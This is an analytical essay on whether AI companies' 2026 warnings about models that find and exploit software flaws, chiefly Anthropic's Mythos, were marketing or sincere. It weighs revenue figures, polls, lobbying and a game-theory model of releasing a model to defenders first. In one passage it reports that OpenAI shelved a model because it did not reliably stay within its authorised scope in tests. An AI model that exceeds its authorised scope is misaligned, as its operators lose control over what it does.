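In 2026 writers applied the term "criti-hype" to the companies themselves. Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?*, published for the telecoms industry in the week of the announcement, describes hype and criti-hype as two ways of raising money, one by promising benefits and the other by offering protection from a threat. This use needs more evidence than Vinsel's did, because it accuses Anthropic of exaggerating for its own gain, whereas a critic can spread a seller's exaggeration by mistake.

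Luccioni and LaCroix argue that claiming a technology can destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power" and therefore its market value. They also argue that protesters who treat AI as a single, independent force help to confirm the claim.

### Does danger sell?

A claim that a model is dangerous can work as an advertisement. In its announcement, Anthropic said that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. A bank's security team can read that as a warning, and a software company can read it as a sign that the next Claude will be very good with code.

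Fortune (2026) argued that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was making an old mistake with this kind of publicity, because airlines learned long ago never to use the word "safety" in their marketing. The comparison only partly works. Airline customers would themselves die in a crash, whereas Anthropic's customers are mostly buying the ability that makes the model dangerous, and much of the danger falls on other people.

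*Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post by an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon. Roon wrote that the laboratories were "burning huge amounts of the commons on public trust in ai" to win small points against each other. On this view, a warning could be profitable for a company that wins a contract with it, even if the industry loses because every AI company shares the resulting distrust.

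### Scarcity, or an unfinished product?

Richard Windsor, an analyst quoted by Fierce Network, thought Anthropic was using talk of danger to disguise an ordinary test phase, in which a few trusted partners would find the bugs. He predicted that just before Anthropic next needed money, it would declare Mythos safe and release it to "anyone who wants it".

Events have partly supported him, since Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after the announcement. But an older model still handled requests about hacking, so the public did not get the ability that caused the alarm. If the danger had been only an excuse for an unfinished product, Anthropic would have had little reason to keep that restriction once the product was ready.

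Restricting a model's release can also be a way to sell it. According to Nolan, a week after the Mythos announcement OpenAI gave vetted customers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained with fewer restrictions to make it better at security work. OpenAI was controlling access to a risky tool and also offering a specialised product to the customers most likely to pay for it.

There is a good reason to restrict a model that has nothing to do with making it desirable. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model the decision as a game in which a laboratory first commits to a release plan, and a defender and an attacker then race over the same flaws. The defender has more steps to complete than the attacker, who needs only a working exploit and can build one from the defender's own patch. In each round an exploit does this much damage:

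damage = d × (1 − c)

Here d is the damage when nobody has the patch, and c is the share of users who have installed it. If a tenth of users install the patch in each round, an attack three rounds after release still does 70% of the full damage.

In the model, the attacker has the shorter path if both sides get the new AI at once or if neither gets it. Giving it to defenders first is best for both the defender and the laboratory, whose payoff is the defender's benefit minus the cost of delaying the public release. The result depends on estimates of AI ability that Landolt and colleagues obtained from a panel of language models, and the payoff includes nothing for publicity. So the model shows that an honest laboratory could have chosen something like Project Glasswing, but not that Anthropic chose it for that reason.

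### Customers, investors and rules

Anthropic's revenue is the easiest gain to measure, but the timing of its growth does not fit the marketing charge well. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) had risen from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion three months later. Anthropic disclosed the second figure the day before it announced Mythos Preview, so the announcement cannot have caused that growth. The leaked draft came out less than two weeks earlier and probably had little effect. A more ordinary explanation is the surging demand Nolan reported for Anthropic's coding and office tools.

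A general reputation for caution may still have helped Anthropic. After the company decided to amend a core safety principle as competition grew, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said it had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" that it was now dropping. But a bank choosing a supplier because it seems careful is different from a bank choosing it because it says its product could cause a disaster.

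Critics have a plausible account of how investors might respond to the warnings, but no direct evidence. ScheerPost (2026) argued that if Anthropic's creation could destroy the internet, people might think it worth giving the company a trillion dollars to own a piece of that power. The Forum post also suggested that Anthropic was building excitement before its share offering. The offering would give the company a reason to exaggerate, but it does not show that anyone invested because of a warning. A prospectus, the legal document that describes a share offering, would be more useful evidence, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in one.

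The evidence that AI companies use warnings to win favourable rules is mixed. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", and 404 Media reported that many of the industry's critics would agree that such talk served the company. Amodei replied that Anthropic had not supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, until it exempted all but the biggest laboratories. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants rules to keep small competitors out, because Anthropic would have to follow rules that those competitors could ignore.

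Another Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic lobbied to weaken strict rules in the European Union, California and New York. If so, the company was resisting some of the rules its warnings seemed to justify. That is consistent with self-interest, though a company can believe in a danger and still think a particular bill is bad.

The export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two products, so if the company had hoped that fear would bring favourable rules, the plan failed.

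### What the warnings cost

Public distrust hurts the AI industry, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from warnings. Nolan cited an NBC News poll from March in which 26% of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Of the subjects in the poll, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular. A Gallup poll found that excitement about AI among young people had fallen from 36% to 22% in a year, which Gallup attributed to fears about entry-level jobs. Both polls measured opinion that had largely formed before Mythos, and neither was about hacking.

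Amodei denied in August that warnings were the main cause of the public's negative view. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he called that view "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that went back decades. He has reason to prefer this explanation, but the polls are compatible with it.

Giving up sales by withholding a model would be better evidence that a company is sincere. Wiblin thought releasing Mythos would probably have pushed Anthropic's annualised revenue "into the hundreds of billions". But even $200 billion would have been almost seven times the April figure, and the model was expensive to run, according to the leaked draft, so Anthropic might not have been able to serve that many customers. Anthropic probably did give up revenue, but much less than Wiblin suggested.

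OpenAI may have given up more in the autumn. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is hard to explain as marketing, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and could not buy this one. It might still have been ordinary quality control, since releasing the model could have cost OpenAI more than delaying it.

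### A motive is not a refutation

Many of the people who dismissed Mythos as marketing made the mistake of treating a warning they did not trust as evidence that the model was harmless. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can build serious exploits, and the company then announces that it can. If she believes the company would have said so either way, she should still think the chance is 30%, and she has no reason to lower it to 5%.

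A self-interested claim can also be true. Anthropic had obvious reasons to advertise Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, and independent testers later found that the model was better at this than rival models.

A sincere warning can still be wrong. Jones used the word criti-hype for the fears of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic saying that AI might wipe out humanity. Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 10%. Coxon's warning is hard to explain as marketing, because he gave up his job at the company he was supposedly promoting, but his resignation shows only that he believes what he says. Jones is right that neither man's prediction is reliable without evidence, though he also calls the risk of AI attacks on critical infrastructure serious.

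### The replies

Anthropic's best defence is that software makers needed the warning. If other companies would soon have similar models, vendors had limited time to find and fix flaws in their software, and silence would have helped whoever caught up next. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. Four weeks after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already doing better on a range of hacking puzzles.

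The duty to warn explains why Anthropic spoke publicly, but it does not fully explain what the company chose to emphasise. Anthropic could have briefed its launch partners privately, as it briefed officials, so publicity was useful mainly for reaching other organisations. Yet the announcement gave those organisations less practical advice than the technical report did.

Defenders of Anthropic also point to its self-criticism. A reader who replied to *Against Credulous AI Hype* thought that long documents admitting mistakes outsiders could hardly have found, such as a fault in how the company trained a model, would be odd marketing. This argument has some force, but admitting small faults can also make a seller's larger claims more believable. An admission is therefore stronger evidence of candour when it concerns the feature customers are paying for.

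"Why did people miss the point on Mythos?", a post by draganover on the forum LessWrong, gives a different reply. It begins by attributing some of the talk of hype to people's "unwillingness to stare into the abyss of our AI future". According to the machine-written summary on PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Mythos model sparks debate over AI safety hype vs. genuine risk*, the post argues that the debate over Anthropic's motives hid a more important point, that AI models keep improving as companies make them larger and that each advance can bring risks nobody predicted.

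The trend matters more than the motives behind one announcement. The British government's tests support the claim that hacking ability was growing quickly, but they do not show that any particular unpredicted risk will follow. Like the marketing charge, the remark about the abyss explains why people hold a view without showing that the view is wrong. Some doubters had specific objections to the evidence, and those objections need answers whether or not the doubters were frightened.

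### Critics and security companies have interests too

*Against Credulous AI Hype* tells readers to treat model releases as advertising, but cites Fort's experiment with small models as "an independent analysis". A reader pointed out in the comments that the business of Fort's company, AISLE, depends on his conclusion that the system matters more than the model. Maintainers confirmed AISLE's later finds, which is a better reason to believe the company, and the same standard should apply to Anthropic.

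Security companies can profit from urgency. When Cisco joined Project Glasswing in April, its security chief, Anthony Grieco, announced "the most consequential shift in the history of our industry", according to Fierce Network. His comments to Reuters six weeks later were much more sober. Cisco's interest in selling security products doesn't make either statement false, but the April statement would have been a poor reason to buy those products.

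Other sceptics have smaller or less obvious interests. When LeCun praised the essay on criti-hype, he was working for Meta, a competitor of OpenAI that released models for anyone to download and would have been hurt by fear of such models. Pull the Plug asks its readers for donations. Vice admitted that its own technology section was "often fond of" criti-hype, which presumably attracts readers.

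### How to tell candour from marketing

A company that exaggerates should be reluctant to open its model to outside testing, publish the model's error rates, make forecasts with dates, or give up sales over a warning. A candid company may also avoid some of these steps, because publishing dangerous details can hurt people, but it should be willing to take most of them. The companies behind the main announcements of 2026 took these steps to very different degrees.

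| Announcement | Outside tests | Published error rates | Forecast that others could check | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Any customer, with safeguards on | None for the rating, but OpenAI admitted its evidence was inconclusive | None | None apparent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Government testers within days; few others until October | For severity ratings in 198 reports; no comparable check of logic flaws | Rivals would need 6 to 18 months; too slow on some tests | Probably, amount unknown |
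| Open letter, August | No model to test | None | Attacks would spread in "the coming months" | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Selected testers for hacking functions; any customer can probe the safeguards | OpenAI said one perfect score might reflect leaked answers | OpenAI "could not rule out" the rating, then confirmed it 25 days later with its own tests | Possibly some, from limits on hacking functions |

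A company can be more candid about its model than its admirers are. Wiblin told his audience that Mythos Preview could turn a Firefox bug into a serious attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for the previous model. *Against Credulous AI Hype* fairly objected that the full success rate fell to 4.4% once Anthropic removed two bugs from the test. The 4.4% figure came from Anthropic's own documents, which Wiblin could also have consulted.

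Anthropic's forecast about its rivals is harder to judge. It was wrong about hacking puzzles but may have been right about building exploits, where GPT-5.5 remained well behind. Anthropic overestimated its lead, as one would expect from marketing. But the error also made the danger look further off than it was, and a company trying to frighten people would have had reason to give a shorter estimate.

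Another reader of the Forum post argued that inventing flaws would be "a very weird marketing ploy", because people would soon find out. The argument holds only if Anthropic publishes the documents behind its hashes on time and someone checks them.

An outsider could settle much of the argument about the "thousands" by checking a random sample of the reported flaws, without waiting for every document. Anthropic would give the full list, in confidence, to a reviewer it does not pay, who would examine 100 flaws chosen at random. If all 100 were real, the share of false reports in the whole list would almost certainly be below about 3%, and if 30 were false, it would be clear that the headline number was badly inflated.
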